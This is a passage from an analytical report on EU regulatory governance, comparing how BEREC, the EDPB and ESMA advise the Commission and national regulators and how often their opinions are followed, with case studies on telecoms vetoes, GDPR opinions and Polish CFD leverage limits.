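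The procedure gave the Commission no stronger power, because a price cap is a remedy. The European Commission's *Consultation procedures in telecoms* says that the Commission may consider infringement proceedings against a regulator that goes ahead without "a thorough reasoned justification". Such proceedings would probably have outlasted the German mobile caps, which were due to expire in little more than a year. A regulator that gave written reasons could therefore keep a measure in force for its full intended term despite opposition from both the Commission and BEREC, unless a national court intervened. *KPN* has since made that riskier by giving competitors a clear standard to use in court.

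### BEREC contradicts the Commission over Austria

The Austrian case was the one in which the Commission went ahead against BEREC's advice. A1 Telekom Austria was selling retail services at average prices below its average costs. If the regulator had based wholesale prices purely on cost, competitors might have paid more for access than they could charge their own customers. The regulator, the TKK, therefore proposed a margin squeeze test, which checks whether the gap between wholesale and retail prices leaves competitors enough room to operate. It combined this test with a cost model for access to local lines, and used the test alone for wholesale broadband.

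The Commission had serious doubts about the cost model and the difference in treatment between the two markets. BEREC found that the TKK had given enough evidence for its choice, that the two approaches were consistent, and that the Commission's criticisms of the cost model mattered little to the case. The Commission nevertheless issued a recommendation on 26 November 2013.

The Commission was entitled to do this, since a duty to take "utmost account" of an opinion leaves room to disagree with it. The opinion still had some value for the TKK. A regulator that keeps its draft must explain why, and one with BEREC's support can cite its peers' reasoned opinion, both to the Commission and in a national court.

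A Czech case from the same year suggests that BEREC's support is not always enough to save a regulator's draft. The Czech regulator had proposed charges for delivering fixed calls that were about twice those in other countries. BEREC said that high prices alone did not justify the Commission's serious doubts, but the regulator still withdrew the draft. BEREC had also advised a closer look at three elements of the calculation, so its criticism may have contributed to the withdrawal, along with pressure from the Commission.

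### Vetoes in Czechia and Malta

Where the Commission has an unconditional veto, a regulator cannot hold out in this way. In November 2021 the Czech regulator notified a plan to regulate O2, T-Mobile and Vodafone, which it considered to have market power in wholesale mobile access. BEREC records that the plan included duties to give access, not to discriminate and to control prices. The Commission objected within a month and vetoed the plan in February 2022. The regulator tried again, and the Commission issued a second veto in March 2023. An important factor for the Commission was that existing obligations in the operators' spectrum licences might solve the problem.

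Malta's regulator wanted to regulate one of two companies with nationwide broadband networks. The Commission vetoed the plan in 2024, saying the regulator had to take account of competition from the other company's cable network. After a veto, a regulator has six months to amend or withdraw its draft, and an amended draft must go through public consultation and notification again. The Commission's review discusses these three vetoes as examples of problems with small groups of competitors, so the total since 2018 may be higher.

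A national court can still overturn a regulator's decision after the draft has passed the Commission's review. In 2018 the Commission allowed a Dutch finding of joint market power, and a Dutch court later annulled the regulator's decision.

The Commission's need for outside expertise helps explain why the procedure includes BEREC even where the veto does not depend on it. The review estimates that the Commission has about 15 full-time staff for its access regulation procedures, while national regulators have about 290 working on market reviews. BEREC's working groups draw on people who do such reviews, so they can check the Commission's objections in a way its own staff could not easily do.

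### Advice on the Commission's own rules

BEREC also advises the Commission on legislation and implementing measures, where there is no national draft to review and neither side has a veto. This is a larger part of its work by number of opinions. According to the evaluation, BEREC issued 46 opinions in support of EU policy-making between 2018 and July 2025.

One of them concerned calls and texts from one EU country to another. EU law caps their price, but since January 2025 a provider that charges the same for domestic and intra-EU communications has been exempt from the caps, subject to a fair use policy. The Commission had to define fair use in an implementing regulation, and in March 2025 it asked BEREC for its opinion on a draft. BEREC (2025) replied on 14 April that the draft set out only basic principles and could discourage providers from using the exemption.

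Under the draft, providers could add surcharges when a customer's use was "significantly higher" than typical. BEREC pointed out that "typical" could refer to the national average, the customer's own habits or the type of customer, and the draft had no rule for choosing between them. It suggested setting the limit at a fixed multiple of the national average.

It also warned that its own statistics should be used with care. The published averages cover only pay-per-use calls and leave out calls included in a bundle, which make up most intra-EU traffic in some countries. The EU average was 4.3 mobile minutes a month, so a limit of three times that, for instance, would be about 13 minutes, which many ordinary customers with a bundle could easily exceed.

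BEREC also wanted providers to warn customers at 80 and 100 per cent of their allowance, and it wanted surcharges limited to perhaps one and a half or two times the normal price cap. The draft required providers to notify the regulator before they acted against fraud. BEREC preferred notification within about three working days afterwards, so that providers could block fraudulent calls at once.

Anyone can check requests this specific against the final regulation. That comparison would not show who persuaded the Commission, because the Commission completes such measures with the Communications Committee, where member states are represented. The Commission must take utmost account of BEREC's opinion, but does not have to publish a reply explaining which suggestions it rejected.

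### The zero-rating judgments

Like the Commission and national regulators, the Court of Justice can depart from BEREC's guidance. It has the final say on what EU legislation means, and in 2021 it rejected an interpretation on which BEREC's guidelines depended.

Zero-rating means a mobile operator does not count the data used by certain apps, such as a music service, towards the customer's monthly allowance. The EU's Open Internet Regulation of 2015 requires operators to treat all internet traffic equally. BEREC's guidelines under that regulation had called for case-by-case assessment of most zero-rating offers.

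In September 2021 the Court ruled on three German cases about offers by Vodafone and Telekom Deutschland. The German courts had asked only about conditions attached to the offers, such as slowing video or excluding use abroad. The Court held that the offers themselves breached the duty of equal treatment, because they treated types of traffic differently for commercial reasons. The conditions were therefore unlawful too.

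BEREC revised its guidelines in June 2022, partly to reflect these rulings, as the consultancy WIK (2023) notes. Nobody had challenged the guidelines, but they became untenable when the Court interpreted the legislation differently in disputes between other parties. A regulator that had studied and followed the old guidelines had met its duty to take utmost account of them and still applied the law wrongly. Operators that had designed their tariffs around the guidelines had no protection either.

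The judgments also limit how much BEREC's agreement helps the Commission. If the two agree on what a rule means, that may settle the matter between them and the national regulator, but an operator can still take the question to a national court, which can refer it to the Court of Justice.

### What the Digital Networks Act would change

The Commission's January 2026 proposal for a Digital Networks Act would repeal the BEREC Regulation and the Code, including Articles 32 and 33 in their present form. Because the new act would be a regulation, its procedures would apply directly to national regulators, whereas the Code had to be written into national law first. In the text circulated by the Council of the European Union, the Commission justifies the reform partly by the need to move from old networks to fibre and advanced mobile technology, and to let operators grow across borders.

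BEREC would lose some influence to the Commission and the planned Office for Digital Networks, as it complained in its first assessment. It would probably also have fewer national drafts to comment on. The Commission argues in its review that the access rules have worked well enough to allow more deregulation, and unregulated markets produce few drafts and few disputes about remedies.

In return BEREC would gain new advisory tasks, including writing guidelines for a mechanism that its own findings give little reason to create. According to BEREC's *Scope of the DNA* (2026), the act would create this mechanism for "ecosystem cooperation" among telecoms operators and companies in closely related sectors, and BEREC's guidelines would cover industry practices. The review links such a mechanism to the way networks exchange internet traffic. Large operators complain that the biggest content companies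 are too powerful to negotiate with fairly. But BEREC's own study found that a functioning market drives this exchange, and most national regulators report no disputes.

The evaluation of BEREC also suggests that the Commission would like a more coordinated adviser. It says that opinions BEREC issues on its own initiative during policy-making should fit better with the overall aims of the EU institutions, to avoid "sending conflicting signals". Asking for better timing would be reasonable, but an advisory body that only agrees with the institution it advises adds little, and the Austrian case shows that BEREC's disagreement can be useful.

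BEREC has not become more cautious so far. Its opinion of 30 March 2026 warned that parts of the proposed Digital Networks Act "could increase operational complexity, administrative burden and legal uncertainty", according to Agence Europe's *BEREC has raised concerns about several aspects of new Digital Networks Act*. The Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of its impact assessments, had also criticised the supporting analysis. The Board's *Impact assessment / Digital Networks Act* gave a negative opinion after a meeting on 17 December 2025, citing serious shortcomings but acknowledging commitments to improve the report. The Commission published the proposal five weeks after that meeting.

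Parliament and the Council will decide on the proposal, and Articles 32 and 33 stay in force until a new act replaces them. Phase II cases continue under these articles. BEREC gave its latest listed opinion in 2026, on a Romanian draft.

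## Data protection: advice backed by a binding ruling

Unlike BEREC, the EDPB can issue a binding decision when a national authority refuses to follow its opinion, but it appears never to have used this power.

### From draft to binding ruling

Article 64(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a national authority to send certain drafts to the EDPB before adopting them. The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) groups them into six categories:

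- lists of the kinds of data processing that require an impact assessment, a study of the risks to people that an organisation must carry out beforehand
- codes of conduct for particular sectors
- criteria for certification schemes and for the bodies that run them
- standard contract clauses for sending personal data outside the EU
- contract clauses that a company has written for its own transfers
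- binding corporate rules, under which a multinational group sends personal data to its own companies abroad

A decision to fine a company is not on the list. Such decisions reach the EDPB only if the national authorities disagree about them.

Suppose an authority sends the EDPB a draft list of processing that requires an impact assessment, and the file is complete on 1 March:

1. The EDPB has eight weeks, until 26 April, to adopt an opinion by simple majority. It can take six more weeks, until 7 June, if the subject is complex. The authority may not adopt its list in the meantime.
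2. The authority must take utmost account of the opinion. If it receives the opinion on 7 June, it has until 21 June to tell the EDPB's chair whether it will keep or amend the draft, and must send any amended text.
3. If the authority does not intend to follow the opinion, in whole or in part, it must give its grounds. Article 65 then applies.
4. Any other authority concerned, or the Commission, may refer the matter to the EDPB. If one of them does so on 1 July, the EDPB has until 1 August to adopt a binding decision by a two-thirds majority, and can extend this to 1 September.
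5. If it still lacks two thirds, it has two more weeks, until 15 September, to decide by simple majority. The chair's vote breaks a tie.

An opinion that only just passed can therefore still become binding, although the authority gains some time.

Article 65(1)(c) of the *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, as published on GDPR.eu, also applies when an authority never asks for a required opinion. The media merger rules have no such provision, as the Hungarian case showed.

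The rules are less clear about who must act after a refusal. Under Article 64(8), Article 65(1) "shall apply" once an authority says it will not follow an opinion, but Article 65(1)(c) says only that other authorities or the Commission "may" refer the matter. If none does, the refusing authority could perhaps keep its draft. The EDPB (2025) guidelines on dispute resolution expressly leave these cases out.

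### Opinions given and refusals recorded

The EDPB had issued 217 opinions on national drafts by the end of 2025. The table combines that total with the single-year figures in the EDPB's reports. The figures for 2020 to 2023 come from subtraction, and the number of general opinions for that period is approximate because the EDPB's count stopped on 1 December 2023.

| Period | Opinions on national drafts (Article 64(1)) | General opinions (Article 64(2)) |
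|---|---|---|
| May 2018 to end of 2019 | 36 | 6 |
| 2020 to 2023 | 132 | about 16 |
| 2024 | 20 | 8 |
| 2025 | 29 | none reported |
| Total | 217 | about 30 |

These figures count opinions, not the drafts that authorities amended. The best evidence on amendments is the contribution that the EDPB adopted in February 2020 for the Commission's first GDPR review. It reported no major problems with the duty to take utmost account of the EDPB's opinions. The regulation had no procedure for checking whether an amended draft contained the requested changes, so the EDPB added follow-up steps to its own rules of procedure, which it said had led to "full implementation" of its opinions. Authorities complained only that the two weeks they had to respond to an opinion could be too short for internal approval.

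According to the EDPB, authorities diverged from none of its first 36 opinions. For the other 181, the only evidence concerns binding rulings. The EDPB (2023) stated in December 2023 that it had never adopted one under Article 65(1)(c). It adopted no binding decisions in 2025, and decision 1/2026 settled a dispute between authorities over a Belgian case about the broadcaster VRT (EDPB, 2026). This evidence does not cover all of 2024 and 2026, and it would not include any refusal that nobody referred to the EDPB.

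A rate near zero is less impressive because many of these opinions gave authorities little to refuse. Of the 29 opinions in 2025, 25 concerned binding corporate rules and four concerned certification criteria. Opinions on binding corporate rules typically conclude that the authority may adopt its draft unchanged. By then, other authorities have usually read the rules under a cooperation procedure that precedes the formal request. The company wants approval and has no reason to encourage a dispute.

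The early opinions are a better test, since 31 of the first 36 dealt with national lists of processing that requires an impact assessment. Authorities had their own preferences about these lists, and an opinion could require them to add or remove items. Yet all of them complied, according to the EDPB. The threat of a binding ruling probably helped, as did the low stakes, since an authority that loses an argument over one item can still investigate the companies concerned.

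The EDPB (2022) published an internal document on what to do when an authority submits a revised version of a list on which the EDPB has already given one or more opinions. Under the regulation, the EDPB need not give a second opinion on the same matter, so it must decide whether a revised list still counts as the same matter.

### Disputes between authorities

Nearly all of the EDPB's binding decisions come from disputes under Article 65(1)(a). When the lead authority in a cross-border case rejects another authority's objection, it must refer the dispute to the EDPB. The EDPB has usually given no opinion on the case beforehand, so these decisions do not show authorities rejecting its advice.

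The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) counted nine such decisions, against about 1,500 drafts from lead authorities. In all nine, the EDPB told the lead authority to amend its draft. These were the cases the authorities had failed to settle among themselves, so they do not show how often lead authorities get the law wrong.

These disputes show that data protection authorities can be stubborn. Authorities reported 289 formal objections to one another's drafts, and the German authorities raised 101 of them. Only 15 per cent of the German objections ended in consensus, compared with all of the Polish ones. The Irish regulator sued the EDPB over parts of three binding decisions from 2022 about Meta's services, arguing that the EDPB had exceeded its powers. The General Court dismissed the actions in January 2025.

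Data protection authorities rarely defy an EDPB opinion on binding corporate rules, but they will strongly contest a large fine or a decision about a major platform. If they had to submit draft enforcement decisions to the EDPB for an opinion, they would probably refuse to follow its advice more often.

Binding decisions also take a lot of staff time. The EDPB estimated in 2023 that each dispute occupies three and a half full-time staff for about three months, after an initial check of the file that had averaged six weeks. The Commission proposed procedural rules partly to reduce the number of binding decisions. The EDPB attributes the absence of binding decisions in 2025 to growing consensus among authorities. That is plausible, but the number of disputes also depends on which large cases reach the draft stage in a given year.

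### General opinions and "consent or pay"

Under Article 64(2), any national authority, the EDPB's chair or the Commission may ask the EDPB for an opinion on a question of general application or with effects in more than one country. Authorities first used this partly to fill gaps in the regulation. For example, they must consult the EDPB on their lists of processing that requires an impact assessment but not on their lists of exempt processing, so the Czech, Spanish and French authorities submitted their exemption lists voluntarily.

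The EDPB reported in 2023 that the national authorities had agreed to request more opinions on general matters, and it issued eight such opinions in 2024. The Commission noted the trend in its 2024 review and asked the EDPB to consult properly before adopting them.

A general opinion does not concern a national draft, so no authority has to reply within two weeks. In the Meta case, the General Court also found no duty to take utmost account of such an opinion. An authority can therefore depart from one without telling anybody, and others will see this only if the authority publishes a decision or guidance that conflicts with the opinion.

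Opinion 08/2024, on "consent or pay", avoided some conflicts with national authorities by covering only large online platforms. The French authority had published criteria for paid alternatives to consent in 2022, and the German authorities had accepted such alternatives in principle in 2023. Both could keep their positions on, for example, news sites. The EDPB also announced broader guidelines, but it did not adopt them in 2025.

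Meta changed its model in November 2024, when it began offering European users a free version with less personalised advertising, similar to the third option the EDPB had recommended. But the Commission was pressing Meta at the same time under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law for the largest platforms. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million over the earlier two-option model, and in December 2025 it announced that Meta would give users a further choice from January 2026.

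It is hard to tell how much of this the opinion caused. The Digital Markets Act itself requires platforms to offer users who refuse consent a less personalised but equivalent service, so the Commission could have reached the same result without the EDPB. The opinion may still have made Meta's position harder to defend, since the Act uses the GDPR's definition of consent.

The main test for data protection authorities would be an Irish decision on Meta's model. If the Irish regulator proposed to accept the two-option version, other authorities could cite the opinion in their objections, and the EDPB could then settle the dispute with a binding ruling under Article 65(1)(a). In cross-border cases, a binding ruling can therefore indirectly back a general opinion. In national cases, the only route to a binding ruling is Article 65(1)(c), and the EDPB has never tested whether it can use that provision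 for general opinions.

### The opinion on AI models

The Irish regulator requested Opinion 28/2024 in September 2024, some months after Meta paused a plan to train AI models on the public posts of its European users. It asked when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, so that the GDPR no longer applies to it. It also asked whether developers could rely on their "legitimate interests" instead of people's consent, and what happens to a model if its training was unlawful.

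The EDPB adopted its answer on 17 December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through ordinary queries, is insignificant. Developers may rely on legitimate interests if the processing is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh those interests. Unlawful training can make later use of the model unlawful, depending on who uses it and whether it still contains personal data.

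The opinion contradicted at least one national position. In July 2024, the Hamburg authority had argued in a discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. A developer can still try to prove that its own model is anonymous, but an authority that follows the opinion cannot assume that all models are.

Authorities then used the opinion in different ways:

- **Ireland.** The regulator reviewed Meta's revised plan and asked for changes, such as clearer notices and an easier way to object. In May 2025 it let the training go ahead and asked Meta to report on how well the safeguards worked.
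- **Hamburg.** The authority considered an urgent order against the same training, limited to Germany, but dropped the idea within days.
- **France.** The authority drew on the opinion in the guidance on AI development that it published in 2025.

Ireland and Hamburg thus initially disagreed about the same project after the same opinion. Neither clearly departed from the opinion, because the EDPB had left each authority to balance the interests itself. The case-by-case wording that protected Opinion 08/2024 from Meta's lawsuit also makes it almost meaningless to measure how often authorities depart from general opinions, because an authority could reach nearly any result on legitimate interests and present it as an application of the EDPB's test.

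The opinion's influence is easier to see in the questions authorities now ask developers. Irish, French and German data protection officials can all ask for evidence on extraction attacks, which few developers would have expected a few years earlier. The EDPB also coordinates enforcement more directly. In 2025 it widened its ChatGPT taskforce to cover generative AI in general, so that authorities could share information on investigations of companies with no establishment in Europe.

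In a 2025 EDPB survey of its members, most of the 18 national authorities that answered said they publish its guidelines without modification, and a few rely only on national versions derived from them. All 18 called the EDPB's work valuable, though they were assessing a body they belong to. The Commission's 2020 review recorded complaints from businesses and civil society that some national guidelines were inconsistent with the EDPB's.

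### Opinions on data transfers

When the EDPB advises the Commission, it cannot back its advice with a binding decision. The main example is its opinion on a draft adequacy decision, by which the Commission finds that a foreign country or international organisation protects personal data well enough for companies to send data there without further safeguards. The GDPR does not require the Commission to take utmost account of the opinion or to reply to it.

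The member states have more power than the EDPB at this stage, because adequacy decisions go through the examination procedure, in which the member states' committee can block a draft. The EDPB must send its opinions to that committee as well as to the Commission, so it may persuade governments even though it cannot overrule them. In 2023 the EDPB welcomed improvements in how the Commission consults it, in particular that it now received all the relevant documents early enough and in English.

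The table compares the EDPB's main requests with what followed.

| Draft decision | What the EDPB asked for | What the Commission did |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2021 | More information on an exemption that restricted people's data rights in immigration matters | Excluded transfers for immigration control from the decision |
| United States, 2023 | Adoption only after US intelligence agencies had updated their procedures; it also raised concerns about bulk collection without prior independent approval | Waited until the agencies had updated their procedures, but adopted the decision without a requirement of prior approval |
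| United Kingdom, six-month extension, 2025 | That the extension remain exceptional | Extended the existing decisions to 27 December 2025 |
| European Patent Organisation, 2025 | Little, since it found the rules largely aligned with the EU's | Adopted the decision |
| United Kingdom, renewal, 2025 | More detailed assessment of some points, and monitoring of onward transfers, the reform of the British regulator and notices that could make companies circumvent encryption | Renewed the decisions until December 2031 |
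| Brazil, 2025 | Clarification of how Brazilian data protection law applies to criminal investigations, and monitoring of limits on transparency | Adopted the decision in January 2026 |

Two things the EDPB had raised clearly did change, but each change had another cause. The Commission excluded immigration data from the British decision after the Court of Appeal in London ruled against the immigration exemption in May 2021, about six weeks after the EDPB's opinion. In the American case, a presidential order of October 2022 had already required the agencies to update their procedures within a year, though the EDPB's request may have discouraged the Commission from adopting the decision early.

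The Commission kept its position on bulk collection despite the EDPB's concern, and in September 2025 the General Court upheld the US adequacy decision. The court held that EU law does not require an independent body to approve such collection in advance, as long as courts can review it afterwards. The EDPB's concern gave the claimant an argument but had no legal consequence for the Commission.

The EDPB's opinions from 2025 are hard to use as a test of the board's influence because it objected to none of the decisions. It mostly invited the Commission to explain more and to monitor developments, which the Commission can do without changing its conclusion. The EDPB may have limited itself to requests that the Commission might accept because it cannot block a decision, or it may have been satisfied with British and Brazilian law, as it largely said it was.

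National authorities face stricter rules than the Commission, even on much smaller matters. An authority that wants to keep one disputed item on a list must explain itself within two weeks and may be overruled, whereas the Commission can open data flows to a country of more than 200 million people without answering the EDPB's opinion.

### What the digital omnibus would change

The digital omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU data law, would move one of the EDPB's tasks from the stricter regime to the looser one. A single EU-wide list of processing that requires an impact assessment would replace the national lists. The EDPB would draft this list, along with a common template and method for the assessments. The Commission would then review the drafts, change them if it saw a need, and adopt them as implementing acts.

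The EDPB complained in 2020 that separate opinions on 31 national lists produced too many documents, and that one opinion for everyone would have been more efficient. A single list would solve that problem. But the EDPB can currently overrule a national authority that rejects its view of a list, whereas under the proposal it could not overrule the Commission.

The proposal would also let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data (data with names and other direct identifiers replaced) stops being personal data for a company that cannot identify the people in it. This power matters more than the lists, because the GDPR does not apply to data that is not personal. The EDPB would give an opinion on the draft rules. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged the legislators to reject a related change to the definition of personal data.

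The proposal, which is not yet law, would as proposed keep the binding ruling that the EDPB issues when an authority refuses to follow its opinion. Binding corporate rules, the subject of most of the EDPB's recent opinions, would still go to it under Article 64(1).

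## Financial markets: comply or explain

A national securities regulator that rejects an ESMA guideline must give ESMA its reasons, and ESMA publishes the refusal, but the regulator does not risk a binding ruling of the kind the EDPB can issue. The rules are stricter for national product bans, where a regulator that disagrees with ESMA's opinion must publish its full reasons itself. ESMA also drafts detailed rules for the Commission, which must follow a set procedure to change them.

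### What Article 16 demands

Article 16 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1095/2010* (2010), which set up ESMA, requires national regulators and financial firms to "make every effort to comply" with ESMA's guidelines. ESMA's (2020) reply form gives regulators four options: they comply, they intend to comply by a stated date, they do not comply with some or all of the guidelines, or the guidelines do not apply in their country. Regulators must give full reasons if they choose either of the last two. Under the standard clause in ESMA's *Compliance and reporting obligations*, regulators comply by building the guidelines into their supervisory practice, even where the guidelines mainly address firms.

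Once the guidelines apply, ESMA treats a regulator's answer that it "intends to comply" as non-compliance, unless its country has no firms or products of the relevant type or has already started to change its law.

"Every effort to comply" sounds stronger than "utmost account" because it concerns the result as well as the deliberation. It demands more in one respect, since every financial regulator must respond to guidelines within two months, even if it has no case to which they apply. A telecoms regulator need not respond to a BEREC guideline until it takes a decision that departs from it.

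A regulator can refuse more easily under Article 16 than under a duty to take utmost account. It must make an effort to comply and give reasons if it does not, but the article sets no standard for those reasons, and ESMA chooses whether to publish them. A duty to take utmost account usually applies to a specific decision that a company can challenge, and after *KPN* a court may examine whether the facts of the case justified the departure.

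### Declared and actual compliance

ESMA publishes a compliance table for each set of guidelines. In 2018 it combined the tables into one overview. The overview shows the compliance status that the regulators themselves declared, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA provides overview of NCAs' declared compliance status with Guidelines*.

The tables generally record agreement. The legal news site Mondaq reported that every member state complied or intended to comply with one set of guidelines on cooperation with supervisors outside the EU, except Slovenia, where the guidelines did not apply. But several regulators rejected guidelines on when banks that act as market makers are exempt from the short-selling rules, and ESMA published their explanations, according to Mondo Visione. ESMA's *Guidelines Compliance Table* (2025) on market abuse in crypto-assets lists Belgium as non-compliant.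 In ESMA's *Guidelines Compliance Table* (2026) on how investment funds handle sudden withdrawals, Austria complies and Belgium only intends to.

National regulators that report compliance may have done quite different things. Ireland's central bank told ESMA that it had integrated the guidelines on checking whether complex products suit a client into its supervisory framework and published them with an explanation. Spain's regulator told ESMA that it complied with the guidelines on funds that use borrowed money because its inspection procedure takes ESMA's guidelines into account, although it had issued no specific rules. Both answers are legitimate, but neither shows what inspectors do in practice. The same table, dated May 2025, still recorded Bulgaria as intending to comply by June 2022. Under ESMA's own rule, missing that date by nearly three years should count as non-compliance unless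 one of the two exceptions applies.

Better evidence comes from peer reviews, in which ESMA and staff from national regulators examine how an authority actually works. After the German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, ESMA reviewed how the German authorities had applied its guidelines on checking companies' financial reports. It found weaknesses in the regulator's independence from the government and in how the authorities monitored the market and examined accounts. In 2025 ESMA reviewed how Malta had licensed a crypto company and found that the regulator had enough expertise but had granted the licence before settling some important issues.

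A regulator could declare in good faith that it complies with every guideline and still have such problems. But ESMA opened both reviews in response to particular cases, so they do not show how often regulators' practice differs from what they declare.

### ESMA's opinions on national product limits

ESMA's opinions on product bans are a better test, because each one concerns a specific national draft that anyone can compare with the final rule. The largest group concerns contracts for difference (CFDs), which are bets on the price of something the client does not own, such as a currency or a share. The client puts up only a margin, a fraction of the position's value, so gains and losses are large relative to the money invested.

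In 2018 ESMA capped the leverage, or ratio of position to margin, that retail clients could use on contracts for difference (CFDs). The caps ranged from 30:1 for major currencies to 2:1 for crypto-assets. ESMA also banned the sale of binary options, which pay either a fixed sum or nothing, to retail clients. These decisions bound firms directly but lasted only three months at a time. ESMA renewed them three times and let them expire in July 2019, when most national regulators had adopted or prepared permanent measures.

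National measures of this kind fall under Articles 42 and 43 of MiFIR, the EU's regulation on markets in financial instruments. A regulator must notify ESMA and the other regulators at least a month before its measure takes effect, except in urgent cases. ESMA must then publish an opinion on whether the measure is justified and proportionate, and on whether other regulators need to act. A regulator that acts against the opinion, or declines to act when the opinion calls for it, must immediately publish a full explanation on its website. Article 43 has stricter publication requirements than most laws that use the phrase "utmost account", though it does not use the phrase itself.

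ESMA (2020) reported that it had adopted 51 such opinions. ESMA's *Product Intervention* lists 26 on CFDs and 25 on binary options in 2019, and eight more since then. The most recent, from November 2025, was on a German measure about "turbos", another leveraged product.

Most of the 2019 opinions were easy to give, because the regulators had copied ESMA's own measure. ESMA's overview records no differences in 17 of the 26 CFD measures. ESMA found the duty to comment on copies so burdensome that it asked the Commission to make those opinions optional. Of the nine CFD measures that differed, ESMA objected to at least four, in whole or in part:

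| Regulator | What ESMA objected to | What the regulator did |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | Higher leverage for "experienced" clients, and weaker rules for sales to some other member states | Kept both |
| United Kingdom | Higher leverage on some government bonds, and an exemption for foreign sellers of similar options | Kept both |
| Cyprus | Protection that varied with the client's country | Kept it |
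| Hungary | Restrictions that applied only to named firms | Adopted a general restriction in 2020 |

Three regulators therefore departed from ESMA's opinion on at least one point. They account for about 12 per cent of the CFD opinions, but for three of the four cases in which ESMA is known to have objected.

Belgium and Romania are missing from these figures because they restricted the products by legislation, and Article 43 covers only measures by regulators. ESMA also considers that regulators need not notify voluntary agreements with the industry, since these are not binding. Its stakeholder group objected that such agreements can have the same effect as a ban, without ESMA scrutiny.

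### Poland keeps its exception

Poland's financial regulator, the KNF, notified its CFD measure on 28 June 2019. The measure copied ESMA's limits with two changes. Experienced clients living in Poland could trade currencies, gold and the main share indices with a margin of 1 per cent, or leverage of 100:1. Polish firms selling in another member state would follow that state's CFD rules, if it had any, instead of the Polish ones.

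To qualify as experienced, a client had to have traded heavily during the previous two years, for example by opening at least ten positions worth €50,000 or more per quarter in four quarters. They also needed a professional certificate, 50 hours of training or a year's relevant work.

A client with €1,000 can hold a position of €30,000 in a major currency pair at 30:1, and €100,000 at 100:1. The firm must close positions once the client's funds fall below half of the required margin. If the client has used the whole €1,000 as margin, that happens when the price moves against the client by about 1.7 per cent at 30:1, or 0.5 per cent at 100:1.

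ESMA's *Opinion of the European Securities and Markets Authority* (2019) rejected both changes but accepted the rest of the measure. It opposed the higher leverage for three reasons. Excessive leverage had been a main cause of the losses that led to the EU limits. EU law already had a procedure for retail clients to become professional ones. And the KNF's own analysis had found no evidence that any group of retail clients lost less money or lost less often. On sales abroad, ESMA objected that Polish firms' clients in countries with weaker rules would get less protection.

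The British regulator had raised a similar concern about leverage during the consultation. Its analysis found that wealthier or more experienced clients did not lose less when they traded at higher leverage.

ESMA published its opinion on 31 July 2019. The next day the KNF's board adopted the measure unanimously with both changes, according to KNF (2019). It took effect on 2 August.

KNF's *Decyzja w sprawie ustanowienia ograniczeń w zakresie wprowadzania do obrotu* (2019) answers ESMA's objections one by one. The KNF argued that ESMA had looked only at losses, although MiFIR also requires a regulator to consider how much investors know and how they are likely to react. Many Polish clients had moved to brokers outside the EU after the 2018 limits, or planned to, and had less legal protection there. The KNF considered it irrelevant whether experienced clients lost less, because its aim was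 to bring them back under EU rules. It added that nobody could supply the data ESMA wanted, because the new category did not exist yet. On sales abroad, it argued that firms facing several sets of rules would otherwise judge for themselves which was stricter, and could exploit the differences.

This answer meets the standards that courts apply to reasons. It states the objections fairly, responds to each and relies on facts about the Polish market. The KNF's best point is that clients were moving to foreign brokers. ESMA acknowledged this but responded only by publishing a warning to firms and promising to monitor. The KNF's weakest point is its claim that losses did not matter. Its own surveys from 2014 to 2018 found that only about one client in five made a profit on such products, so clients who returned to Polish firms at 100:1 leverage would regain legal protection but probably still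 lose money.

The KNF clearly considered the opinion, but there is no sign that the opinion changed the outcome. The KNF had only a day between the opinion's publication and its own vote. It issued a separate public statement defending its position about three weeks after the measure took effect, according to Forex Club's *The PFSA issues a statement regarding an experienced customer and ESMA's opinions*.

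ESMA may impose its own temporary limits when national action does not adequately address a threat, and these take precedence over national measures. It has not used this power in this case, and its list of interventions contains only the 2018 measures and their renewals. ESMA had complained that renewing limits every three months took a lot of work, and a new EU-wide measure to correct one country's exception would have been hard to justify.

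*Capital Market Cannot Function Like Gambling* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that the exception was still in force in May 2026. By then the KNF was reviewing how firms sell CFDs, particularly how they assess clients' experience and knowledge. In March it had fined the Polish broker XTB 20 million zloty, partly over questionnaires that did not measure clients' experience properly. In August, *KNF Keeps CFD Review Open as XTB Shares Fall Nearly 7%* (Chmiel, 2026) reported that the review was continuing without a draft rule or timetable. Nothing suggests that ESMA's opinion, issued seven years earlier, prompted the review.

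### Britain, Cyprus and Hungary

The United Kingdom, then still a member state, gave the most technical answer. ESMA had capped leverage on government bonds at 5:1, but the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set a limit of 30:1 for the bonds of certain governments. In its notice, the FCA explained that it had applied ESMA's method to historical prices and found that these bonds justified the higher limit. British firms still had to apply 5:1 when selling to clients in member states that had adopted ESMA's limits.

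The FCA also extended its rules to options that work like CFDs, which ESMA's measure had not covered. It exempted sellers based in other European countries unless they had a British branch or agent, arguing that British clients rarely bought these options and that it could not practically police firms it did not supervise. ESMA therefore objected to a gap in a rule that was otherwise stricter than its own.

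Hungary's central bank had no power to adopt general rules on CFDs, so it restricted four investment firms and one bank by name. ESMA found that the restrictions protected those firms' clients adequately but were not justified and proportionate, because they left out every other provider. The central bank told ESMA in March 2020 that the legislature had given it this power the previous December, and a general restriction applied from 10 April 2020. The central bank had agreed with ESMA about the content of the restrictions from the start, so this case is weak evidence of whether an opinion can change a regulator's mind.

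Many CFD firms that sell across Europe are based in Cyprus, where the regulator had proposed leverage of up to 50:1 for some clients. When ESMA rejected the Polish exception, Golovtchenko (2019) pointed out in *ESMA Shoots Down Poland's 100:1 Leverage Proposal* that the reasoning also counted against the Cypriot plan. According to Nikolova, in *ESMA issues positive opinion on Cypriot restrictions for CFD offering*, the regulator had dropped the 50:1 limit by the time ESMA published its opinion on Cyprus that autumn.

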